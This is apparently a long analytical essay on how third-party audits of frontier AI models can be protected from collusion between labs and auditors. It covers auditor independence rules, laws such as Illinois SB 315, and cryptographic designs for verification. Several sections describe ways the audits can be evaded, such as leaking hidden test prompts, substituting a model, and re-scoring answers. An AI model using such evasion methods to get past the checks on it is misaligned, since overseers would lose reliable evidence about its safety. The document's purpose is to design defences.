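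Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* describes a revised scheme, dated January 2015, with random allocation, a predetermined fee and expert rechecks. It is less clear whether the scheme worked as well at full scale. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that the state could supervise it properly, and Duflo and colleagues had themselves warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

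### From 473 plants to a handful of labs

Random back-checks are weaker when each arbiter does few audits. A Gujarat team with 15 plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, would escape all checks $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%, of the time. At the same rate, an AI arbiter that examined two models a year would escape 64% of the time. To give it the Gujarat team's chance of facing at least one check, the regulator would have to re-examine about 81% of its audits. With so few labs, repeating every important audit is the sensible policy and should be affordable. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that even a small levy on the industry could pay for far more auditing than exists now.

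The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. In January 2026, the paper estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading AI systems. Auditors also specialise, so a lottery for a particular test might have only one or two qualified entrants. Rules on shareholdings and past employment would exclude some of them. A lab that knows the whole pool can also stay on good terms with everyone in it before the draw.

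Paying the arbiter from a central fund ends only its dependence on the lab for fees. A pollution auditor needs little else from a plant, but an AI evaluator would still depend on the lab for models and computing credits. A legal right of access would reduce the lab's influence over the arbiter more than changing who pays it would.

The back-checks were also easier than repeating an AI audit would be, because two people can measure sulphur dioxide in the same chimney with the same instrument. To repeat an AI audit, the second party needs a preserved copy of the right model and new prompts of equal difficulty. For some questions, such as whether a lab's safety culture is adequate, it has nothing to measure. Learning how a lab works also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, but this would give the arbiter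 and the lab more time to become friendly.

The experiment is still a good reason to distrust an AI audit system that relies on licences and rotation while the lab chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat had nearly that system, and its auditors reported made-up numbers. The 80% improvement is a poor guide to how much AI audits could improve, because it came from a market with dozens of audit firms, standard instruments and a regulator that sometimes cut off a factory's electricity.

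### What *Frontier AI Auditing* and AEF-1 ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out the fullest list of independence rules for AI auditors. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they own. Audit firms should separate auditing from consulting and avoid depending on any one client. Staff moving between auditors and labs, in either direction, should observe cooling-off periods. The paper also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and standard contracts, so that a lab can't choose the auditor with the most lenient terms.

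Many of these rules have exceptions because the field is small. A person who has just left a lab might still join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The paper notes that a lead auditor could then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, and it suggests that lead auditors sign their findings. Rules on owning shares are also hard to apply strictly, because former lab employees often can't sell theirs and an ordinary index fund may own a little of several labs. The paper leaves the details of these cases to later work.

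The paper says an auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, since the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on it. Insurers could pay instead, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Other possible sources of funding include funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and businesses that use AI in sensitive work. The paper endorses none of these, citing a lack of evidence, and asks for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI helped write the paper, and its rules would bind their employers. That may explain some of the rules' flexibility, though experts are also in short supply.

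Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, AVERI and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. As *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it, the forum's first standard, AEF-1, bars fees that depend on results and gives evaluators freedom over their methods. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Reports should state who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the lab put on access and publication.

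Disclosure barely changes the bargain between the lab and the evaluator, because the lab can still choose, pay and drop the evaluator. But it does let readers discount a report. Under AEF-1, readers of the FrontierMath results would have learned about OpenAI's funding from the start. However, a disclosure rule only reveals ties that the evaluator admits to, and an arbiter that has taken a bribe is unlikely to disclose it.

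### What the law requires

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to examine its internal controls and its compliance with the law. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and follow generally accepted auditing standards (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The comparable California and New York laws require no independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

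The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the two may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, which is the incentive that undermined audits in Gujarat.

The law makes exposure somewhat more likely because it protects whistleblowers and requires developers to publish audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But the penalties are small. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with only the state's attorney general able to enforce them. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The audit also covers only whether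 a developer follows its own safety plan, so an honest auditor would have to report that a developer complied even if its plan was weak.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Companies would still hire their own auditors.

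The European Union's AI Act has the strongest rule on who selects the arbiter. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts, who must be independent of AI providers. This power is for investigating cases in which the Commission lacks information or suspects a serious risk, and it doesn't create a yearly audit. For routine evaluations, the EU relies more on a voluntary Code of Practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies that sign the Code must obtain independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors.

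In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that replaced an auditor it disliked would face embarrassment at most.

| Law or proposal | What it is | Who selects the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
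| California SB 813 | Bill for voluntary certification | The developer, from approved bodies | Presumably the developer |
| California AB 1405 | Bill to register auditors | The company that wants the audit | The same company |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law, for investigations | The European Commission | The Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Presumably each company | Presumably each company |

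Only Article 92 takes both decisions away from the lab, and the Commission will use it occasionally at best. Illinois will produce far more audits, but the labs will choose the auditors. A state could combine the two by keeping the yearly audit and letting a public body assign the auditor and set the fee. The labs could still pay the fee through that body. Illinois already charges them assessments that help fund its regulatory system, as Cooley notes, so this would be a modest extension.

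### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit that has promoted the approach in SB 813, wants governments to license "independent verification organisations". Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued for this in an article that Scholl summarises and criticises in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Under the proposal, the government would decide which outcomes count as safe, and private verifiers would work out how to test for them. A developer that opted in would need a certificate from one of the verifiers, and in return would get partial protection from liability. A verifier that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence.

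Governments struggle to hire AI experts and to rewrite technical rules every few months. Competing private verifiers might do both better, and Fathom expects the competition to improve the science of measuring safety. Freedman also hopes to separate factual findings from political decisions. Scholl doubts that this is possible, noting that vaccines remain politically contested even though their safety is well established.

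Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would compete on leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's verifiers would. An agency that refused to relax its ratings would have lost its share of a booming market at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lax verifier, because other people would bear much of the harm.

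The threat of losing a licence may not help much. Scholl notes that FTX's accountants were fined just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange failed, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Liability protection makes the incentives worse. It increases $G$, because a certificate protects the lab from lawsuits as well as reassuring its customers, and it reduces $F$ if the lab keeps that protection after the certificate is found to be false. A law that grants this protection should at least cancel it when the lab knew that the verifier had cheated.

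Random assignment would stop labs from shopping for a lenient verifier, and verifiers could probably still compete. Scholl is more pessimistic and argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. But in the second year of the Gujarat experiment, auditors assigned by lottery still competed, because the most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the worst quarter. An AI regulator could also pay accurate verifiers more, or give more assignments to those whose findings hold up when somebody else repeats the test. Verifiers would then have a reason to develop better methods and would gain nothing by pleasing the labs.

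This answer works only where the regulator can measure accuracy. The regulator can retest a claim that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, but it can't easily score a claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because a wrong verdict may look right for years. Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies is strongest for claims about catastrophe. A government that licensed verifiers to make those claims would lend its authority to opinions that nobody could check in time.

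### Who checks the body that supervises the auditors

Licences, lotteries and back-checks all need a body to run them, and a lab could try to corrupt that body instead of the arbiter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the accounting regulator whose inspection lists leaked to KPMG. This body would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the accreditation of auditors who failed. To inspect an audit, it would sometimes have another auditor repeat it with the same access.

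To guard against capture, the paper proposes that the new body have rules on conflicts of interest, more than one source of funding, and standards approved by government. Much of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would be able to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the body. This would make it harder for a country to help its own labs pass, though governments that compete over AI may not agree on a board.

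These defences mostly protect the people at the top, but it was staff below them who leaked the PCAOB's lists. A supervisor that decides which audits to repeat holds the same kind of secret as an arbiter with hidden prompts, and its staff may also hope for jobs at labs. It needs its own cooling-off periods and whistleblower channel, and as few people as possible should see its list in advance. Choosing the audits at random after the arbiters have filed their reports would help more, because there would be no list to leak before then.

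Another inspector placed above the supervisor would also need checking. Outsiders can judge the supervisor more easily if it publishes how many audits it repeated, how often the second result differed from the first and what it did about the differences. A supervisor that repeated 50 audits and never found a discrepancy would need to explain why, since even honest auditors make mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that independent watchdogs publish assessments of auditors at least every quarter, but it lists AI companies among those who should pay for this work.

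## Dividing the arbiter's power among several parties

A protocol can divide the arbiter's job among several organisations instead of placing more inspectors above the arbiter. The aim is to require the lab to corrupt more than one organisation, but how many it must corrupt depends on the design. Some designs protect the audit as long as one organisation is honest, while in others a single dishonest one can ruin it.

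### Splitting a secret into shares

The earlier toy scheme split a digit between the arbiter and the lab, and anyone holding both pieces could recover it. A threshold scheme splits a secret among $n$ parties so that any $t$ of them can recover it together, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the evaluator wants to share the secret number 7 among five arbiters so that any two can recover it. It uses clock arithmetic with 11 hours, so 13 becomes 2 and every number lies between 0 and 10. It picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line $7 + 3x$. Arbiter number $x$ receives the height of the line at $x$, so the five shares are 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. The first two arbiters know that the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of $-8$, which is the same as 3 on this clock. They subtract 3 from 10 to get 7, the height at zero. An arbiter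 with only one share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits that share with some slope.

To require three arbiters, the evaluator uses a parabola, since two points don't determine one. In general, a threshold of $t$ takes a polynomial of degree $t-1$. With real prompts, the evaluator would encrypt the file and split only the key among the arbiters. An evaluator could hand out useless shares, so the arbiters need to check that their shares fit together. Verifiable secret sharing lets them do this without reconstructing the secret.

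### Choosing the threshold

Any $t$ arbiters can open the secret early, and any $n - t + 1$ can stop it from being opened at all by withholding their shares. Raising the threshold makes a leak harder and a blockade easier. If each of five arbiters is corrupt with independent probability 0.1, the chance that exactly $k$ of them are corrupt is

$$\binom{5}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{5-k}.$$

| Threshold | Corrupt arbiters needed to leak | Chance | Corrupt arbiters needed to block | Chance |
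|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.046% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

With a threshold of three out of five, a leak and a blockade each take three arbiters, but the two are rarely equally bad. A leak of hidden prompts may go unnoticed and cannot be undone, while a blockade is obvious and the evaluator still has its own copy of the prompts. A threshold of four therefore looks better. Honest arbiters can also lose their shares or go out of business, which is a reason not to require all five.

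The same arithmetic applies to verdicts. If a "pass" needs signatures from four of the five arbiters, a lab with a bad model has to corrupt four of them, but two arbiters that favour a competitor can block a good model from passing. As with Kofman and Lawarrée's two supervisors, the lab would also have to split its bribe, in this case among four arbiters.

### One cause that corrupts them all

With five independent arbiters, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 0.0086, compared with 0.1 for a single arbiter, and the chance that all are corrupt is 0.00001. But real arbiters aren't independent. They may share a funder or depend on the same lab for access to models. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), who designed the *Verde* system described below, warn about related faults among providers that use the same data centre.

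Suppose there is a 5% chance that one such cause corrupts all five arbiters, and that otherwise each is corrupt with independent probability 0.1 as before. Then

$$P(\text{majority corrupt}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.00856 \approx 0.058,$$

$$P(\text{all corrupt}) = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.050.$$

The shared cause accounts for about 86% of the risk of a corrupt majority. It raises the chance that all five arbiters are corrupt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. A single arbiter exposed to the same cause would be corrupt 14.5% of the time, about 2.5 times as often as a majority of the five.

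Adding more arbiters of the same kind hardly helps. With nine arbiters, the chance of a corrupt majority is still 5.1%. Keeping the original five and halving the shared risk from 5% to 2.5% lowers that chance to 3.3%.

Replacing one of the five arbiters with an outsider that the shared cause can't affect barely improves a majority vote, because the other four still form a corrupt majority whenever that cause occurs. If the protocol needs only one honest arbiter, the replacement cuts the risk of failure from 5% to about 0.5%, because the outsider would also have to be corrupt. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure for AI evaluators could well be higher, since most of them need access from the same few labs.

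### Computing on shares

Secret sharing protects the prompts while the arbiters store them, but to run the test, someone would normally have to reassemble the prompts on the same machine as the weights. Whoever controls that machine would then have the power of a single arbiter. Secure multiparty computation avoids this because the parties compute directly on the shares.

The arbiters can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. Suppose the five arbiters hold the shares of 7 from the example (10, 2, 5, 8 and 0) and also shares of 2 from the line $2 + x$ (3, 4, 5, 6 and 7). Each arbiter adds its two shares and gets 2, 6, 10, 3 or 7. These results lie on the line $9 + 4x$, so any two arbiters can recover the sum, 9, although none of them has seen the 7 or the 2. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so it takes three arbiters to recover the product,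 and further multiplications would raise that number again. To get back to a line, the arbiters must exchange messages after multiplying. A neural network performs billions of multiplications, so running one this way requires a lot of communication.

In the running example, the lab would split its weights into shares, and the evaluator would do the same with its prompts and answer key. The arbiters would jointly compute the 300 answers, compare them with the key and reveal only the total. No single arbiter could leak the prompts or the weights, because none would have seen either.

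Whether several arbiters could subvert an audit by colluding with the lab depends on the protocol. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) explain in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that protocols that need a majority of honest parties are often much faster than those that need only one. Protocols also differ in what they let the corrupt parties do. Under "passive" corruption, the colluders pool everything they see but still run the software correctly. A protocol secure only against passive corruption does not protect against an arbiter that alters the score.

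The lab and the evaluator can also run the computation between themselves. This leaves no arbiter to corrupt, and the lab has no reason to help anyone steal its own weights. Rajore and colleagues tested this arrangement, but with software that assumes both sides run it faithfully and know the model's architecture. A lab that wants to cheat can't be relied on to do so, and the architecture may be one of the lab's secrets.

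### What multiparty computation cost in 2024

Rajore and colleagues compared the cost of three arrangements using Llama2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, and a test of 5,153 items.

| Where the test ran | Seconds per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Third party's machine | 0.053 | 25.5 GB |
| Sealed hardware | 0.054 | 25.5 GB |
| Multiparty computation | 12.269 | about 199,000 GB |

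Multiparty computation took about 230 times as long as using the third party's machine. At these speeds, 300 prompts would take 16 seconds on that machine and about an hour by multiparty computation. An hour would be bearable for an important audit, but each timed item had only 100 tokens (word fragments), and models now often write thousands of tokens to answer one question.

Training takes much longer. In the experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, three parties on a fast local network needed 5.4 days to fine-tune a language model with 85 million weights on 2,500 examples, even with a protocol secure only against passive corruption.

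These figures are now out of date. Rajore and colleagues noted that such systems were sending less data every year. A hundredfold improvement would make multiparty computation practical for a model the size of Llama2-7B, but leading models are almost certainly far larger.

### Arc and its receipts

Multiparty computation hides the inputs but does not verify that they are the right ones, so a lab could still enter a substitute model. Lycklama and colleagues point out that even a trusted auditor has this problem, since the parties may change their data or model before handing them over. Their framework, Arc, uses receipts to tie each audit to the model and data the parties actually used.

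Suppose several banks pool their records to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications, and a customer it rejects later wants to know why. The process has three stages.

1. **Training.** Each bank commits to its records, and the computing parties check that the records they receive match the commitment. They train the model, commit to it and to the random numbers used in training, and jointly sign the list of commitments. Each bank checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs too. The model's owner keeps the result as a training receipt.
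2. **Use.** When the customer applies, the owner supplies the model together with the training receipt. The computing parties check that the two match, compute the decision, and add commitments to the application and the decision. The owner signs this longer receipt, and the customer checks it before accepting it.
3. **Audit.** The customer sends her receipt to a group of audit parties and picks an analysis from an approved list, such as which details of her application mattered most. The audit parties check the owner's signature, so nobody can demand an audit of a decision that the model never made. The customer, the owner and the banks then enter their inputs as shares and prove that these match the receipt. Only after that do the audit parties run the analysis, and only the customer sees the result.

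Checking a large input against an ordinary hash is very slow inside a multiparty computation. Arc instead treats the numbers in the input as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the party supplying the input commits to that polynomial at the start. During the audit, the parties pick a random point and use the shares to compute the polynomial's value there. They add a random number so that the value reveals nothing. The party that made the commitment must then prove that its committed polynomial gives the same value. Two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point, so an altered input would almost certainly fail the check. For the 85-million-weight model, these checks added 11 minutes to the training time, while hashing would have added 1.1 days and an older kind of commitment 16 weeks.

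Arc also identifies who cheated. If the application doesn't match the receipt, the customer is at fault, and if the model doesn't match, its owner is. This works because an honest customer accepts only a receipt that she has checked, so a later mismatch must come from whoever supplied the input. In many other protocols, a cheater can crash the computation without anyone learning who did it, which would let a lab stop any audit it disliked. Arc's audit stage identifies a party that quits the computation, but only to the audit parties. Lycklama and colleagues decided against a proof that outsiders could check because it would have been too slow, so the public has to trust the audit parties about who was to blame.

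Arc's guarantee assumes that at least one party that supplies inputs or receives outputs is honest, and that at least one computing party is honest in every stage that uses multiparty computation. The underlying software may require more honest computing parties. The experiments used three computing parties and a type of protocol that tolerates only one corrupt party, so at least two of the three had to be honest.

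### Refereed delegation

If the weights are public, or the lab is willing to give copies to several arbiters, refereed delegation can check a result with much less computation. In this method, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, a client gives the same computation to several providers and compares their results. Only one provider has to be honest, rather than the majority that a vote would require, because the client can find out which providers are wrong with little computation.

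If two providers start from the same data and end with different results, they must have diverged at some step. Each provider commits to its intermediate states by hashing them. A referee compares the two hashes from the middle of the computation to see which half contains the divergence, then repeats this within that half until it finds the first disputed step. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then reruns only that step, and the provider that got it wrong loses.

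Verde, by Arun and colleagues, adapts this method from ordinary computer programs to neural networks. The providers save checkpoints while training a model, and the referee finds the first interval in which the checkpoints' hashes differ. The providers rerun that interval with finer checkpoints until they narrow the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which the providers disagree, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the evaluator could be the referee instead of trusting someone else. The method also works when the providers run a finished model on test prompts.

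Honest providers have to get exactly the same result, but different chips often produce different results because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. A machine that keeps three digits calculates $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ as 100, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ as 101. Verde therefore comes with software that makes every chip perform the operations in the same order. On one type of chip, this roughly doubled the time needed to run a Llama model with 8 billion weights, so two providers together would use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. The 2025 version worked only when each provider used a single graphics chip, whereas labs spread their largest models over many.

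Verde assumes that at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to resolve. Five colluding arbiters that all report 270 correct answers would therefore pass the 70% model. By the earlier figures, the probability that all five collude is 1 in 100,000 if they are independent and 1 in 20 with the shared cause.

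The design gives secrets no such protection. Every provider sees the weights and the prompts, so any one can leak both. With five independent arbiters, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 41%. Refereed delegation is therefore a good fit for models that anyone may download but a poor one for a lab's unreleased model. The referee can also settle only steps that have one right answer, so it cannot rule on a human marker's opinion of a partly correct reply.

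### Drawing a random sample without trusting anyone to draw it

Some audits depend on a random sample. The owner of a hidden test may let outsiders inspect a sample of its items, or a supervisor may repeat a sample of past audits. Whoever chooses the sample can rig it or warn the lab. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, November 2026) presents a protocol that also divides this power.

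The owner of the test commits to every item separately, signs the list of commitments and sends it to several registration servers run by independent operators. The list names the current round of a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. A server accepts the list only if the number due two rounds later isn't out yet, then signs a receipt with the time of arrival. When that number appears, a public formula combines it with the hash of the list to select which items the owner must reveal. Any selected item the owner doesn't reveal counts as bad. Anyone with the receipts can repeat the calculation.

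The draw is fair under two assumptions. First, the number of beacon operators who collude must be below the beacon's own threshold, since a group that reached it could learn the beacon's number early. Second, at least one of the servers whose receipts the inspector requires must be honest and have a clock accurate to about a second. A corrupt server could accept a list after the draw and sign a false time, but the inspector requires a receipt from every server, and the honest one would refuse to issue a receipt for a late list.

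An owner might also register the same items several times, with small changes, and show only the luckiest draw. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample has 100, a single draw misses all the bad ones 35% of the time. With five attempts, the chance that at least one draw misses them all is 88%. The inspector therefore fixes a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the inspector asks the servers directly what the owner registered, so the owner can't drop an unlucky draw and blame a faulty server.

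If an audit requires a receipt from every server, one failed server spoils it, as with a threshold of five out of five. In tests with three local servers and artificial delays, 126 of 140 registrations reached all three in time when the owner's software used its own clock to help pick the round. Karamuk and colleagues hadn't yet used the current version in a live system.

Even a fair 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including a bad item if there is just one on the list, though it will almost certainly include at least one if there are 50. The protocol also can't show that the owner listed every item, and an owner that can return under a new identity can start again. These limits matter less for a supervisor choosing which audits to repeat, because outsiders can usually count the audits. The supervisor could use the beacon to make that choice once the arbiters have filed their reports.

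### Arbiters that don't talk to each other

Adding arbiters can also make a protocol less safe, as Küpçü and Lysyanskaya showed in 2010 for fair exchange. In this kind of protocol, the lab and the evaluator swap items, and an arbiter steps in only if there is a dispute. No protocol can guarantee a fair swap without an arbiter. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya studied the obvious way to divide the arbiter's role, in which several arbiters hold shares of the items and a party that doesn't get what it was promised collects enough shares to recover it. The arbiters don't communicate, and each honest arbiter can either complete the exchange or cancel it, but can't switch afterward.

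Suppose there are five arbiters, each side needs three of them to recover the other's item, and the lab has corrupted one. The lab asks two honest arbiters to cancel the exchange and the other two to complete it. The two that complete it and the corrupt arbiter give the lab the three shares it needs to read the prompts. When the evaluator asks for the weights, the two arbiters that cancelled can't help and the corrupt one refuses. Only two are left, so the evaluator can't recover the weights, even though all four honest arbiters followed the rules.

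Changing the thresholds doesn't solve this. Let $T_L$ and $T_E$ be the numbers of arbiters that the lab and the evaluator need, and let $F_L$ and $F_E$ be the numbers of corrupt arbiters on each side that the protocol should tolerate. A dishonest lab can recover its item with exactly $T_L$ arbiters and cancel with the rest. That leaves the evaluator with $T_L - F_L$ honest ones, and the same argument applies to a dishonest evaluator, so fairness requires

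$$T_E \leq T_L - F_L \quad \text{and} \quad T_L \leq T_E - F_E.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $F_L + F_E \leq 0$, so the protocol fails if even one arbiter is corrupt. With five independent arbiters, it fails 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single arbiter.

One solution is to give the arbiters synchronised clocks and a deadline, as in an earlier protocol by Avoine and Vaudenay. In the example, the lab first sends the evaluator its weights as encrypted shares that only the arbiters can decrypt. The evaluator sends its prompts, and the lab should then release the weights. If it doesn't, the evaluator takes the prompts to $k$ arbiters before the deadline. Each honest arbiter decrypts its share for the evaluator and forwards the prompts to the lab. An evaluator that has corrupted fewer than $k$ arbiters can't get the weights without giving up its prompts, because it needs at least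 one honest arbiter, which will forward them. An honest evaluator succeeds as long as at least $k$ arbiters aren't colluding with the lab. With five arbiters and $k = 3$, the exchange therefore stays fair even if either party has corrupted two arbiters. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved that this protocol can't work with fewer honest arbiters.

The other solution is to let the arbiters communicate and agree on whether to complete or cancel. The number of messages then grows with the square of the number of arbiters, which is a serious problem in the large peer-to-peer networks that Küpçü and Lysyanskaya had in mind, where arbiters may not know each other. Five organisations auditing an AI model can easily handle that many messages, and they have to communicate anyway to check that the lab sent them all the same model.

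But arbiters that talk to each other can also collude more easily. Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme for making two corruptible supervisors expose each other works only if the supervisors can't communicate. As a reasonable compromise, the arbiters could work separately, commit to their findings, and exchange messages only through a log that the lab, the evaluator and a regulator can all read. They could still communicate privately, but they would have no legitimate reason to do so.

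## Making the arbiter's work checkable

Even when five organisations share the arbiter's job, the public still has to trust them about the result. A protocol can also require the arbiter, whether one organisation or several, to publish commitments as it works, so that a false score leaves evidence outsiders can find.

### Commit, sample and open

In the running example, the lab's model gets 210 of the 300 hidden prompts right, and the colluding arbiter wants to announce 270, the pass mark. Suppose the audit now has these steps.

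1. The evaluator commits separately to each of the 300 prompts and its right answer. It publishes the commitments and gives the prompts and answers to the arbiter.
2. The lab publishes a commitment to the model's weights and settings, and gives the arbiter the weights.
3. The arbiter runs the test and records the model's answer and score for each prompt. It publishes the total score and a separate commitment to each of the 300 records.
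4. A public randomness beacon issues its next number, and a formula that everyone agreed on beforehand turns it into a list of ten items.
5. The evaluator and the arbiter open their commitments for those ten items to an inspector. The inspector marks the answers again and runs the ten prompts on a copy of the committed model.

The arbiter has to fix all 300 records before anyone knows which ten the inspector will see, so it can't tidy up just those ten. If it re-scored 60 failures as passes, each opened item has a 20% chance of being a false one. The chance of finding at least one is

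$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{60}{300}\right)^{10} = 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

This calculation treats the ten draws as independent. The inspector never opens the same item twice, so the exact probability is slightly higher, at 89.7%. Opening twenty items raises it to about 99%. The inspector can also draw only from the 270 claimed passes, where false passes make up a larger share. Ten draws then include at least one false pass about 92% of the time.

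Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a more general formula for $k$ checks when a cheat has altered $m$ of $n$ answers:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a cheating arbiter fails to recognise a check in advance. If the arbiter could recognise half of the checks, the probability in the example would fall from 89% to 65%. Drawing the list of checks after the arbiter has committed keeps $q$ at 1.

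An 89% chance of exposure is a strong deterrent. In the earlier illustration, 71% was enough even when the lab stood to gain ten times as much from a false pass and would lose it all if exposed. A single false score could still be an honest mistake, so the next step is to mark all 300 answers again.

If the arbiter re-scored only 19 answers to raise a model's score from 251 to 270, ten openings would include at least one of them slightly less than half the time, and raising that chance to 95% would take 43 openings. If the openings are public, everyone can check the marking without trusting the inspector, but the evaluator has to replace 43 prompts before the next audit. Showing them only to the inspector lets the evaluator reuse the prompts but adds another party that could leak them.

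### Which methods of cheating the spot check exposes

| What the arbiter did | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Re-scored 60 failures | A false score, with 89% probability |
| Wrote better answers into the records | Answers that the committed model doesn't give |
| Ran a substitute model | Answers that the committed model doesn't give |
| Discarded 67 failures | 233 records for 300 committed prompts |
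| Repeated the test and kept the best run | Nothing, unless the protocol fixes the model's random choices |
| Leaked the prompts | Nothing |
| Passed on the evaluator's methods | Nothing |

A substitute model is easy to spot if the test asks for free-text answers, because two models rarely write the same text, so an inspector who reruns even a few prompts will see different answers. The inspector must be able to reproduce the arbiter's run exactly, so the parties have to agree on the type of chip or use software like Verde's that makes different chips give identical results. They also have to fix the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. If these come from a beacon number issued after the lab has committed, the arbiter has only one valid run and can't repeat the test until the model passes by chance.

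Opening the records helps less when a human or another model has to judge the answers, because an inspector can disagree with a generous mark without being able to prove it was dishonest. One precaution is to have separate graders commit to their scores before they learn whose model they are marking. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes this for language models that grade other models, with the commitments recorded on a public ledger. In the paper's pilot, seven models scored answers to 58 questions with and without the name of the model that wrote them, and some scores changed when the name appeared. The samples were small, and with so many comparisons a few differences would turn up by chance. The precaution is still sensible, but an arbiter that knows whose model it ran can defeat it by telling the graders.

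Leaks are the most serious gap. Commitments fix what the arbiter did with the prompts during the test, but they do not show whether it shared them beforehand. An arbiter that sent 200 prompts to the lab in advance can open any ten records and pass the check, because the committed model did give those answers.

### Making sure everyone sees the same record

The spot check also fails if the arbiter can keep several versions of its records. It could prepare many sets of 300, each with a different 60 of the 90 failures re-scored, and wait for the beacon. Once it knew which ten items the inspector would open, it would produce a set in which those ten were scored honestly. To prevent this, the arbiter has to publish its commitments before the beacon issues its number.

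An append-only log is a public record that its operator can extend but can't alter unnoticed. In the simplest kind, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash, and anyone who had saved the latest hash would notice.

The web has used such logs for years. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement about which public key belongs to the bank's site. Hundreds of companies can issue certificates, and a thief who breaks into any one of them can impersonate almost any site, as happened after break-ins at the issuers DigiNotar and Comodo. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, issuers enter their certificates in public logs, which the bank can watch for certificates it never requested. A thief can still obtain a false certificate, but using it carries a high risk that somebody will notice.

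Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, pointed out weaknesses in Certificate Transparency. Monitors discover a false certificate only after an attacker could have used it. The log's operator can also show different versions of the log to different people (equivocation). By their account, an attacker could defeat the system with the secret keys of one certificate issuer and two log servers. An AI audit that kept its commitments in a single log would similarly depend on the log's operator.

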